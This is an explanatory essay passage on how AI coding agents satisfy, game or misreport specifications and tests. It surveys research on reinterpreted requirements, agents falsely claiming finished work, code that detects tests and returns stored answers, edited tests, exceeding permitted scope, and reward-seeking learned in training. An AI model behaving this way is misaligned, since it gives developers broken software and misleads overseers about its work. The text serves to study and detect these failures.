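Wang and Zhang's main example concerns cattrs, a Python library that converts raw data into structured objects. The task was to let the library keep going when some fields of the input fail to convert. The result should record which fields worked and which failed, and have a method called `refine` for supplying better data afterwards. According to the task, `refine` returns a new result, "fixing failed fields with new data while preserving structured fields". Take an object with three fields, a, b and c, where a converted properly and the other two failed. Someone now calls `refine` with data that repairs b but also happens to contain a different value for a. An agent running on the model DeepSeek V4 Flash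 went through these steps:

1. It considered applying the new data only to the failed fields. That would repair b and leave a alone, as the task requires.
2. It saw a drawback. Field c, for which there was no new data, would lose its original error message. The agent wanted to keep that message, although the task doesn't ask for this.
3. It considered merging all of the original input with all of the new data and converting everything again. This keeps the error for c, but the new value for a overwrites the old one.
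4. It wrote in its reasoning that this was "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable", and decided to read "preserving" as meaning that the fields are still there in the result.
5. It built the merged version, which failed two of the task's 69 tests, so the whole task counted as failed.

The agent could have handled both the error message and the field by keeping the original input and applying new data only to the failed fields. On another attempt, described below, it did this and passed all 69 tests.

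Wang and Zhang sorted the reasons into four types and counted how often each appeared in two models' reports about their plans for DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks in large repositories. Epoch AI and other evaluators also use DeepSWE to compare models.

| Type of reason | What the agent concludes | GPT-5.6-Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended reinterpretation | The requirement can be read in another way, and the code meets that reading | 36 | 77 |
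| Narrowed scope | Some of the situations it covers will not arise | 22 | 95 |
| Lowered standard | A weaker version is good enough | 19 | 32 |
| Perceived conflict | It clashes with another requirement and can give way | 13 | 23 |
| Total | | 90 | 227 |

The reports came from 61 of the 113 tasks for GPT-5.6-Luna and 105 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Two other coding agents labelled the reports, and one of the researchers settled disagreements. The counts include cases where an agent was still undecided, and nobody checked whether each reported choice broke its requirement in the final code. The counts therefore show how often agents consider such reasons, which is more often than they act on them.

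All four are easy to imagine in the export. An agent narrows the scope of requirement 4 if it assumes that no customer's name will contain a quotation mark, and the row for the Old "Mill" Bakery is then broken. It lowers the standard of requirement 6 if it settles for the web server's log.

### Getting an agent to reconsider

Wang and Zhang's remedy, SATISFIX, interrupts the agent once, just before it starts to write code, when it has made many of its choices but has not yet built anything on them.

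The first message is written as if from the maintainers who wrote the task description and may revise it. In it, they ask the agent to list any requirements it has decided not to follow to the letter, what it plans to do instead, and why. This makes the agent an adviser on the description, so it can mention a choice without having to regard it as a mistake. In the cattrs task, the agent replied that its design "violates a strict reading" of the requirement and called the wording ambiguous.

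The next message admits that the earlier one did not come from the maintainers, apologises, and states that the task has not changed. It asks the agent to list the alternatives to each reported choice and plan how to check them against the task description, but not to decide yet. A last message asks it to carry out the plan, decide whether to keep or change each choice, and finish the task. The cattrs agent reread the sentence about preserving fields and went back to changing only the failed fields.

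With GPT-5.6-Luna, SATISFIX raised the share of DeepSWE tasks solved in one attempt from 44.25% to 50.22%, averaged over four runs of all 113 tasks. It also cost about 40% more per task. Wang and Zhang compared it with three established ways of getting a model to correct itself:

| Method | What the agent does | Tasks solved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | Works as usual | 44.25% | $0.64 |
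| DeCRIM | Lists the requirements and checks its work against each | 44.25% | $0.65 |
| ProgCo | Writes and runs a program to verify its work | 46.24% | $0.81 |
| Self-Refine | Criticises and revises its work over several rounds | 46.24% | $2.02 |
| SATISFIX | Reports its departures, then reconsiders them | 50.22% | $0.90 |

DeCRIM, the approach many careful developers would think of first, brought no improvement. Wang and Zhang attribute this to the agent checking its work while still holding the premises that misled it. A DeCRIM-style list for the cattrs task would include "preserves structured fields", but an agent that has already taken "preserving" to mean "still there in the result" can honestly tick that item. The DeCRIM agents also took slightly fewer steps than agents with no correction at all, so the checks probably led to few changes, which fits this explanation. However, four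 runs are too few to rule out a small benefit.

Agents also have trouble turning a specification into a working check, whatever assumptions they start from. *SpecGuardBench* (2026) tested four coding agents on building checks from written specifications for 291 tasks. Depending on the agent, the checks missed a program that broke the specification on 18% to 35% of tasks and rejected a correct program on 15% to 27%. A separate agent that sees only the specification at least doesn't inherit the reasoning of the agent writing the program. That may be why, in Sion and April's trials, such an agent raised a question about empty payment keys that the agent writing the program never raised.

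To see which part of SATISFIX mattered, Wang and Zhang removed its parts one at a time, with one run for each version:

- The full method solved 49.6% of tasks.
- When the researchers dropped the adviser role and asked directly about departures from the task, it solved 43.4%, the same as the unmodified agent in its first run.
- With the report but no reconsideration, it solved 47.8%.
- When they replaced both steps with a request to review the plan for mistakes, it solved 44.2%.

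The reconsideration step accounts for only two of the 113 tasks here, which could easily be chance. The adviser role accounts for seven and is more convincing, particularly because the request to review the plan also repeated the task description, so rereading the description doesn't seem to be what helps.

The main result is probably real but not very precise. The standard deviation of the pass rate across runs was nearly 3 percentage points for both the plain agent and SATISFIX. With four runs each, the 6-point difference between them has a standard error of about 2, so chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain it. SATISFIX also gained 3.8 points with DeepSeek V4 Flash, 5.5 with Qwen3.8-27B and 4.4 with GPT-5.6-Luna in a different harness. Its 4-point lead over Self-Refine is less certain, with a standard error of about 2.4. Six points on DeepSWE is about seven of its 113 tasks,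 and rerunning the same tasks can't show how the method would do on others.

SATISFIX helped most on tasks where GPT-5.6-Luna reported specification satisficing, as the theory predicts. It solved 55.7% of those 61 tasks, compared with 47.1% for the plain agent. On the other 52, the two were nearly level at 42.3% and 40.9%. But SATISFIX did worse than the plain agent on 36 tasks where DeepSeek V4 Flash had reported three or more satisficing choices, perhaps because reopening many decisions disrupts the plan. About half of the DeepSWE tasks also remained unsolved, so most failures must have other causes.

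A developer could ask the same question without pretence, because she did write the specification and can revise it. Before the agent writes code, she could ask where it intends to depart from her wording and why, then settle each point herself. The list would be short, since GPT-5.6-Luna reported fewer than one such departure per task on average and DeepSeek V4 Flash reported two. Wang and Zhang didn't test a version in which a person makes the decisions, but a person wouldn't share the agent's reasons for accepting the departures.

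### Later work that breaks earlier work

A requirement can also be met on Monday and broken on Thursday. Feng and colleagues designed FeatureLoop to catch this. Each task builds up one feature over two to eight stages, and after every change the researchers rerun the checks for all earlier stages. They ran each task in three ways, with the same final requirements:

| How the agent received the requirements | Average of 12 models | GPT-6 Astra |
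|---|---|---|
| All at the start | 40.3% | 59.0% |
| In stages | 51.6% | 68.9% |
| In stages, with reports of what was failing | 64.1% | 72.1% |

Agents did worst when they had the complete specification from the start. List length may be part of the reason, as in the essay experiment, but the staged runs also gave the agents more turns to work and find their own errors. In either case, a developer who has written 40 requirements can hand them over in stages.

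When work is done in stages, requirements that were met earlier can fail later. Of the requirements that had passed and were checked again, 11.4% failed a later check. In one task, on the chat application NextChat, an agent repaired an early fault and then introduced an error that stopped the code from running properly. The error remained while the agent added more features.

After the agent failed a stage and received a report of what was wrong, it got everything working within two more attempts only 15.4% of the time. In 20.9% of cases where it fixed a particular requirement, another stated requirement was still unmet. These were stages the agent had already failed once, so they were harder than average.

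The agents in Yang and colleagues' experiment responded much better to correction. After one message naming the rule they had broken, they ran the required checks in at least 90% of cases. Running a skipped command is a separate step, whereas repairing a feature can mean changing several parts of a program that have to be consistent with each other. Inconsistencies in how parts of the program handled shared data accounted for about a third of the failures on the FeatureLoop tasks that no model solved.

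Breakages accumulate as agents keep changing a project. In *SWE-CI*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 100 tasks, each a stretch of a real project's development, to work through in up to 20 rounds. The stretches covered 233 days on average. They counted a regression whenever a change made a previously passing test fail. Most of the 20 models avoided regressions in fewer than a quarter of the tasks, and only two, both versions of Claude Opus, did so in more than half.

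By the same compounding formula, if every task took all 20 rounds, a 7% chance of breaking something in each round would leave only about a quarter of the tasks unbroken. The models in *SWE-CI* date from March 2026 or earlier, and each company's newer models always scored higher overall than its older ones, so current agents should do better. FeatureLoop, which included GPT-6 Astra, suggests that the problem persists.

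Rerunning all earlier tests after each change catches such breakage only where tests exist. The export has no test for the audit log, so rerunning the tests would not catch breakage there.

### Reports that the work is finished

Wang, Qian and colleagues compared the final reports of the agents in *AgentSWE* with the agents' own records of their work. In 6 of 42 reports on newly built products, and 3 of 19 on attempts to improve an existing product's score, the agent claimed completions that the records contradicted. In all nine, the agent said the work was complete. The records did not contradict any report in which the agent admitted partial failure. In 13 of the 33 deliveries that added features, the product, itself an agent, also reported outcomes that its own logs or stored data showed had not happened.

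The figure of nine out of 61, about 15%, includes only reports that contradicted evidence the agent had. It excludes cases where an agent tested a stand-in for the real feature, saw the test pass and reported in good faith that the feature worked. It also excludes most specification satisficing, because an agent that has accepted the server log as an audit log sees no missed requirement to report.

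An agent's closing report is most useful to the developer when the agent admits a problem. If it writes that it could not get the audit log working, she can probably believe it. But she learns little about requirements 5 and 6, which no test covers, from a claim that all six requirements are met. She still has to try an export without the permission and check the log herself.

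## Choosing the tests the agent may see, and code built only to pass them

If the developer writes the two missing tests and gives the agent all six, the agent is much less likely to leave out the audit entry, but it may write code to pass the tests rather than to meet the requirements behind them.

She could instead hide all her tests, or show some and hold back the rest. Every option has a cost:

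| What the agent gets | What this helps with | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| All tests, with permission to edit them | The agent gets an error message for every fault the tests detect | It can change a test or fit its code to one, and the developer has no independent check |
| All tests, read-only | The same, and the tests stay as she wrote them | The agent can still fit its code to them |
| Some tests | The agent gets errors about the main behaviour, and she keeps an independent check | She has to write more tests and keep them where the agent can't read them |
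| No tests | The agent has no test to fit its code to | It misses faults that its own checks don't reach |

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured part of the trade-off in letting agents see the tests. They altered the tests of existing programming tasks so that an agent could pass only by violating the task description, which it had been told to follow. When the tests were hidden, agents almost never passed the altered tests, but they also solved fewer of the original tasks. Making the tests read-only restored performance on the original tasks and stopped agents from editing the tests, but not from writing code that recognised a test and treated it specially.

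### Measuring the gap with held-out tests

A developer can measure how far to trust an agent's score on the visible tests by holding back other tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) did this for 30 large programming tasks, ranging from a parser for a common data format, which takes about 1,500 lines of code, to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. Each task came with a specification, some starter code and an average of 59 visible tests, each of which checked one feature. An average of 93 held-out tests per task checked whether the features worked together, as the specification required. A reference program for each task passed all the visible and held-out tests, so a perfect score was possible.

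Zhao and colleagues then calculated:

Gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

One task was to build a database that supports SQL, the standard language for querying databases. To list the departments with more than ten employees, for example, the database has to join the table of employees to the table of departments, group the rows by department, and filter the groups by size. The visible tests checked joining, grouping and filtering separately, and one agent's database passed all of them. But the agent had written separate code for each operation, and the grouping code couldn't find columns that came from the join. The database passed only 35% of the held-out tests, a gap of 65 percentage points.

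All the agents scored close to perfect on the visible tests, but the worst gaps grew with the size of the program. Zhao and colleagues found that the 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rose by 27 or 28 points (the paper gives both figures) for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. Length explained only about a fifth of the variation, so it's a poor predictor for any particular project.

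Zhao and colleagues attribute the growth to the number of possible interactions between features, which rises faster than the number of features. A program with 10 features has 45 pairs, and one with 30 has 435. The benchmark's design probably contributed too. The long tasks had about nine times as much code as the short ones but almost the same number of visible tests, an average of 54 compared with 53. Some of the growth may therefore come from thinner testing rather than from length itself, and a team that adds tests as its software grows might see a smaller increase.

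The stronger models had smaller gaps, although they scored hardly better than the weaker ones on the visible tests. The agents in the study included Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, both from before the summer of 2026. Current agents would probably do better on the same tasks, but people also give them larger tasks.

### Whether the gap measures gaming or inability

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking. The name fits their most striking case, where an agent had to write a compiler to translate programs in the C language into instructions a computer can run. The agent delivered 2,900 lines of code that recognised each visible test program and returned a stored answer, but could not compile any other program.

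The same agent had written a real compiler earlier in the run:

| Version | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real compiler, 7,900 lines | 53% | 43% | 10 points |
| Lookup table, 2,900 lines | 97% | 0% | 97 points |

The search procedure around the agent tried many versions and selected those with the best scores on the visible tests, so it chose the lookup table. A developer does the same on a small scale when she runs an agent five times and keeps the result that passes the most visible tests. If she chose by results on held-out tests instead, she would keep the real compiler.

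Deliberate exploits like this were rare, however. Most of the gap came from edge cases the agent had missed or from features that worked only in isolation, as in the SQL database. Zhao and colleagues say the agent that built the database was not deliberately gaming the tests. So the gap measures how much the visible score overstates the quality of the software, whatever the reason.

To see whether agents only lacked information, Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL task, widened by 25 points on the C compiler, and barely moved on several other tasks. Apparently, the agents could build a database whose parts worked together once they had a test that exposed the problem. On the compiler, they seem to have struggled to pass more tests at once because a change in one part of the code affected so many others. The compiler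 result and the larger gap for weaker models both look more like inability than gaming.

The SQL result is imprecise because that task had only 11 held-out tests, each worth 9 points, so a 26-point improvement is about three tests. A gap can also shrink without the software getting any better, since harder visible tests may lower the visible score. The real compiler had a gap of only 10 points and still failed more than half of the held-out tests, and a program that does nothing has no gap. The held-out score is therefore the better measure of the software, and the gap shows how misleading the visible score would have been.

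When a developer finds a gap, the remedy depends on its cause. If the agent lacked information, she can show it one test of the kind it failed. If the work was too hard, she can split it into smaller stages. If the code detects her tests, she should throw that code away. She can often find it by searching outside the test files for distinctive test data, such as "Smith, Jones & Co."

Asking the agent whether it has been gaming the tests is less reliable. In an earlier version of their study, Zhao and colleagues had agents review their own work after each apparent improvement. They measured the share of cases where the visible score improved but real performance didn't. On 43 tasks that involved speeding up code for graphics chips, the reviews reduced this share from 78.5% to 59.1%. On ten tasks such as scheduling and packing, it rose from 44.1% to 64.8% with the same reviews.

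### Near-perfect scores and dead libraries

Code can also pass every test and still not be what the developer asked for. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) gave agents a working data table for web pages, with sortable rows and resizable columns, written with the web toolkit React. The agents had to rebuild it with Angular, another web toolkit, as a reusable library that other programs can call. The React version served as the specification, so the intended behaviour was clear.

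Ma and colleagues had 222 tests of that behaviour, and the original table passed all of them. A library has no visible behaviour until some application uses it, so the tests operated a small demo application in a browser. Agents that could run the tests saw only each test's name and whether it passed, not its code.

Both agents were GitHub's Copilot CLI, one running Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5. Each did the task three times under each of three conditions, for 18 runs in all. In the first condition, the agent had no access to the tests. In the second, it could run them but was told to treat them as "a development aid, not as the goal". The third condition dropped that instruction and some of the guidance about how to work.

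Ma and colleagues also audited each library for four features: row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. For each feature, they checked whether the demo used the library's code. They counted a feature as dead if the library contained it but the demo had its own copy and never called the library's, and as absent if only the demo contained it.

| Condition | Agent's model | Tests passed, out of 222 | Runs with dead or absent parts |
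|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | Claude Opus 4.7 | 165, 177, 189 | 0 of 3 |
| No tests | GPT-5.5 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 3 |
| Tests, with the warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 0 of 3 |
| Tests, with the warning | GPT-5.5 | 161, 221, 222 | 2 of 3 |
| Tests, without the warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 2 of 3 |
| Tests, without the warning | GPT-5.5 | 221, 221, 222 | 3 of 3 |

In the run that scored 161, the agent had access to the tests but never ran them. It built a real library with gaps, as the agents that had no tests did. All 11 runs in which the agent used the tests scored at least 221, and seven of them had dead or absent parts.

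Without the tests, agents had only the request for a library to work from. They delivered real libraries, but these lacked between 33 and 74 of the tested behaviours. The agents had written their own unit tests, but those didn't click, drag or press keys in a browser, so they couldn't reveal failures that occurred when a user did. One agent considered testing in a browser and decided against it because "the unit tests cover the logic".

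The tests gave an agent a list of 222 named behaviours and a way to check each one, but they did not check whether the behaviour came from the library. Often the quickest way to make a failing test pass was to put the feature straight into the demo. One of the GPT-5.5 agents wrote that it would "implement only the behavior the harness can observe". Another reported that it had built sorting, selection and resizing into the library, but there was no library, and all the code was in a single file of 1,758 lines.

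To confirm the audit, Ma and colleagues used a no-op ablation, in which they replaced a library function with one that does nothing and reran the relevant tests. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed, so the library's resizing code had not contributed to the score. When they made the same change to a Claude library that the demo did use, 12 of the 29 tests failed. Across all the ablations, the tests still passed for all twelve unused parts, and some failed for each of the three used parts they tried.

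Some of the damage was outside the four parts. In all three runs where the Claude agent was given no tests, it wrote its own tests and the file needed to publish the library. It wrote neither in the six runs where it was given tests, although four of those libraries were otherwise sound.

Ma and colleagues don't call this reward hacking, because the tests were fair and the agents did produce the tested behaviour, but it fits the broader definition. The study covers one task and two agents, with only three runs per condition, so it can't show how common the problem is or whether the warning helped. It does show that an agent can get a near-perfect score without producing the deliverable, even when it never sees the test code. Holding back more tests of the same kind wouldn't have helped, because they would also have run against the demo.

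"Reusable library" was a written requirement with no test, much like the audit log in the export. A second small application that could use only the library would have tested it. The no-op check takes even less work. If the developer asked the agent to use the existing function for formatting amounts, she can make that function return nothing and run the export tests. If they still pass, either the export doesn't call the function or the tests don't check the amounts.

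### Direct cheating

Some agents go further and edit the tests, or write code that recognises a test and returns the expected answer. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave three commercial coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems and test files they could read and change. On the 145 problems with sound tests, this cheating was rare. Codex, running GPT-5, wrote answers to specific tests into its code on 0.7% of problems, and Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, did so on 2.1%. Google's Gemini CLI changed the testing script once.

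The other nine problems had tests that broke the problem's own rules or accepted only one of several correct answers. Codex wrote answers into its code on four of the nine, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two. Nine problems is a very small sample, but the difference between the two groups is large, and it makes sense because an agent can't pass a test by doing better work if the test rejects correct programs.

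In *ImpossibleBench*, every task had a test like that. On tasks from real software projects, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time when one test had a wrong expected result, and each pass meant it had violated the task description. When two tests contradicted each other, it passed 54% of the time. On contest problems with one wrong expected result, it passed only 2.9% of the time. The instructions for these runs told agents to stop and explain if they found a flawed test.

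These rates don't predict how often an agent will cheat on ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists. Gabor and colleagues also point out that some of the "cheating" was correcting a wrong test. The agents had been told not to do that, but many developers would want them to.

Stricter instructions greatly reduced cheating on the simpler tasks. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of contest problems with contradictory tests when instructed to follow the specification and pass all the tests, but on 1% when instructed to stop at a flawed test and not to shape its code around the tests. The stricter instructions didn't noticeably reduce its success on the unaltered problems. On tasks from real projects, a similar change lowered its cheating rate only from 66% to 54%.

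GPT-5 is now an old model, and newer models generally have lower cheating rates, though not zero. *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, or 20% when instructed not to, compared with 45% and 37.5% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished.

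The most recent figures come from *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), which tested models on tasks that each offer a tempting shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in about 10% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in about 30%. In one task, Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34% to 7% after peralice added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark. The same line hardly changed Fable 5.1's rate. If that result holds up, a model that rarely takes shortcuts on an obvious test may take them more often in real work. peralice calls the findings, which come from only a couple of days' research, very tentative.

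*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest cheating rate METR had detected in any public model with its standard harness. OpenAI reports that, when faced with difficult or impossible tasks, Sol went beyond the target it had permission to work on 48% of the time, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. This measures whether a model stays within its authority, but a model that does so can still game a test.

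A chess experiment suggests that whether a model uses a tool can depend heavily on its instructions. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told GPT-6 Astra that the task would evaluate its ability to play chess. Astra used a chess program in all 20 attempts and never mentioned it in its final answers. After Hoang added instructions defining "your own ability" as what the model could work out for itself, Astra didn't use the program in any of five attempts. It's arguable whether the first 20 attempts were cheating, since a model trained to use tools might count them as part of its ability, but its failure to mention the program is harder to excuse.

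For the export, the developer could forbid the agent to change the tests or write code that depends on particular test data. She could also ask it to report any test that seems wrong.

### What held-out tests catch and miss

Held-out tests are good at exposing code that contains stored answers. In *EvilGenie*, no such code passed all the held-out tests on the problems with sound tests. But a failed held-out test doesn't prove that the agent cheated. Of the 14 solutions that passed every visible test but failed a held-out one, seven were reward hacking, and three relied on shortcuts that weren't correct in general. The other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an edge case.

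Shortcuts can also get through. Claude Code wrote three solutions that passed every test, visible and held-out, but weren't correct for all inputs. Suppose a shortcut gives the wrong answer for a share f of the possible inputs, and the developer holds back k tests with randomly chosen inputs. Then:

Chance that at least one test exposes the shortcut = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If the shortcut is wrong for 5% of inputs, 10 random held-out tests have a 40% chance of exposing it, and the developer would need about 60 to reach 95%. *EvilGenie* held back at most 10 tests per problem. Carefully chosen tests do better than random ones. For the export, one customer name containing a quotation mark is a more useful test than 50 ordinary names.

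*SpecBench* suggests choosing held-out tests that combine requirements. In one test, the developer could filter the page to unpaid invoices for the Old "Mill" Bakery, press Export, and check the rows, the quotation marks and the audit entry. She should keep this test outside the repository, because an agent that searches the project for the invoice page may also find the test.

Held-out tests also become less useful as the agent learns about them. If the developer pastes a failure message into the chat, the agent has effectively seen that test. She can describe the failed requirement instead, but after several rounds even that reveals a lot. *Building to the Test* shows that an agent can work towards passing tests when it knows only their names and results. So she'll need to keep a few tests for the end or write new ones.

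A second language model can check the code for cheating. This worked very well on the contest problems in *EvilGenie* but is less dependable on larger programs. On *ImpossibleBench*'s tasks from real projects, the checking model caught between 42% and 65% of the cheating, depending on the model and the kind of task. It missed one case because the agent had justified violating the task description as "backward compatibility", meaning that the software should keep working for people who rely on the old behaviour. This excuse resembles the reasons agents give in specification satisficing, and it isn't clear whether it was sincere.

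### How training on test results encourages gaming

AI companies train coding models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a programming task many times and an automatic grader scores each attempt, often by running tests. Training then makes the behaviour that scored higher more likely. If code that only fits the tests scores as well as code that works, training encourages both. Zhao and colleagues cite a benchmark on which this kind of training raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%.

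A model may also learn a more general habit of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. As long as the grader rewards what users want, this model behaves exactly like one that tries to do what users want, so you can't distinguish them by ordinary testing. Højmark and colleagues distinguished them by changing what a model believed about its grader.

They used saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that aimed only at capability, without safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained the copies further on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty, and the other copy's documents described the reverse. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor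 to be honest.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

So by late in training, whether the model kept its promise depended far more on what it thought the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend across 14 coding evaluations with harmless choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. The models increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference over that of users or OpenAI's leadership. In a separate experiment, an open model that had been trained in reward hacking shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

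This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce the habit, but it doesn't show that current products have it to the same degree. o3 dates from 2025, and the versions in the experiment lacked the safety training that companies give models before release. Companies' growing use of reinforcement learning is still a concern.

Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model with this habit may go to great lengths to pass tests if it predicts that they determine its reward, and would put its effort elsewhere if it predicts that they don't. A developer might therefore tell the agent that she will check every requirement separately, whatever the test results. This is easy to do, but it may not be enough. The gaps in *SpecBench* appeared even though its specifications stated that people would use the features in combination.

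### Tests that are stricter than the specification

Even a careful agent will fail a test that requires something the specification doesn't. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used set of programming tasks from real projects. An automatic filter flagged 286 of its 731 public tasks. After agents investigated the flagged tasks, a researcher judged 200 of them to be broken. Five software engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

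The faults were mainly of four kinds, all of which could occur in the export:

| Fault | What it would look like in the export |
|---|---|
| The test is too strict | The specification leaves the column order open, but the test accepts only one |
| The description leaves something out | The test requires dates like 05/12/2026, and the specification doesn't mention a date format |
| The test covers too little | One customer name with a comma stands for every awkward field |
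| The description misleads | The specification requires 2026-12-05, and the test requires 05/12/2026 |

The best model's score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but the high score is also hard to interpret. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks had tests that accepted incomplete work, but the engineers named that as the main fault in only 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks.

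OpenAI attributes much of the strictness to the tests' original purpose. Programmers wrote them to check one particular change to a project, not to judge every possible way of making that change. A developer who reuses her project's old tests to judge an agent's new version of the code faces the same problem.

If a visible test is too strict, the agent will usually adapt its code. That is harmless for the column order, but it could make the code worse in other cases, and the results from *EvilGenie* suggest that overly strict tests make cheating more likely. If a held-out test is too strict, the developer will see a gap where none exists and send back correct work. Before blaming the agent, she should look for the sentence in the specification that the failed test is based on. If there isn't one, she can change the test or add the sentence. For the column order, the test could look up each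 value by its column heading instead of comparing the whole file with a stored copy.

She won't find every such test herself, so it helps to let the agent flag them. Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and refer a task to a person when they thought it contained an error. On the tasks with contradictory tests, this cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a fairly small loss on the unaltered tasks. It reduced Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less. If the agent stops to ask why the columns must be in a certain order, the export is delayed by a few minutes, but the developer gets a better test.

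## Tests the agent writes itself, and how to measure their strength

The developer still has no tests for permissions or the audit log, and the easiest way to get them is to ask the agent. Agents write tests quickly, and the tests usually pass, partly because an agent can keep changing a test until it passes. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, the software engineer Dan Luu quotes a compiler engineer, Em Chu, who finds that models aim for tests "thorough enough to smuggle a feature through human code review."

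### Tests that pass without verifying anything

Weak tests take a few recurring forms. In the examples below, `assert` makes a test fail if the statement after it is false.

Suppose the agent's code adds quotation marks only around fields that contain a comma. The agent runs it on an awkward name and copies the output into a test:

```python
def test_name_with_quotation_marks():
    row = format_row(['The "Old Mill" Bakery', "120.00"])
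    assert row == 'The "Old Mill" Bakery,120.00'
```

Requirement 4 calls for quotation marks around this name, so the expected value is wrong. The test will therefore fail as soon as someone fixes the code.

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code in LLM-Generated Unit Tests*, tested 11 models on 318 pieces of code from real Java projects with known bugs. Overall, models that saw the faulty code wrote more tests asserting the wrong behaviour, and fewer that exposed the bug, than models that saw the corrected code. For example, one function should treat two pieces of text as equal if they contain the same characters, even if the program stores them as different types of object. The faulty version returned false for "abc" stored in two ways, and a model that saw this code wrote a test requiring false.

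A test can also replace the code it is supposed to check. Programmers often use a mock, a stand-in for something that is slow or awkward to run in a test, such as a payment service. In this test of requirement 5, the stand-in replaces the export itself:

```python
def test_no_file_without_permission():
    with patch("app.export_invoices", return_value="error"):
        assert app.export_invoices(user="guest") == "error"
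```

The stand-in always returns "error", so the test passes whether or not the application checks permissions.

Other tests run the real code on inputs that are too simple to expose a fault:

```python
def test_rows_match_filter():
    invoices = [{"number": "A-1", "status": "unpaid"}]
    assert apply_filter(invoices, "unpaid") == invoices
```

The only invoice matches the filter, so code that ignores the filter passes too. A second invoice, already paid, would expose the fault.

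Finally, a test may check only its own preparations:

```python
def test_audit_entry():
    log = AuditLog()
    log.add(user="dana", action="export")
    assert len(log.entries) == 1
```

This test adds the audit entry itself and never runs the export. Luu came across an elaborate version of the same problem in 2025, after asking OpenAI's Codex to prove that a particular change had introduced a bug. Codex made a video of the feature working before the change and failing after it. Luu then tried the real program by hand and found that the change had not caused the bug. Codex had filmed an artificial browser environment designed to show the failure.

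Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined how six models worked on 500 real bug reports in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*. The test files the agents wrote contained more statements that print a value than assertions, so the agents seem to have used the files largely to see what the program was doing rather than to check it. GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% of the reports and wrote new test files for only 2.4%, while Kimi K2 Thinking solved 63.4% and wrote them for 97.6%. Encouraging four of the models to write test files, or discouraging them from doing so, made no significant difference to how many reports they solved.

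Such files can still help an agent navigate the codebase, but a developer shouldn't count them as verification. She may also lose useful checks. *Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project* reports that agents ran many of them as throwaway commands and saved them only when asked.

### How agents use mocks

Mocks are often necessary, for example to avoid charging a real card during a test. *Executable but Unfaithful* (Ning, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a good one. A payment program may try a charge up to three times, but should retry only if the bank's system times out. The mock bank times out once and then accepts. A correct program stops after the second call, but a faulty one makes a third call even though the payment has gone through. Both programs report success, so both pass a test that checks only the result. A test that also requires exactly two calls catches the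 fault.

Ning and colleagues removed the mocks and the checks on them from 165 sets of tests and asked models and agents to restore them. Three agents, all running DeepSeek V4 Pro, were better than the model alone at producing Java tests that passed (71% to 89%, compared with 44%). But on the Python tasks, the agents reproduced only 37% to 47% of the original checks on how the program used its mocks, while DeepSeek alone reproduced 72%. Mini-SWE-agent reproduced the smallest share, yet 96% of its tests passed. A mock can differ from the original and still be reasonable, so a check that wasn't reproduced isn't necessarily an error, but the results do show that getting tests to pass and checking the right interactions are separate skills.

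Agents also appear to use mocks a little more often than people do. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, analysed 1.2 million commits from 2025. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of those by agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the others. Part of the gap seems to reflect which projects use agents. Within projects where agents were very active, the typical shares were 36% for agent commits and 28% for the others. Within projects where agents were less active, they were 27% and 24%.

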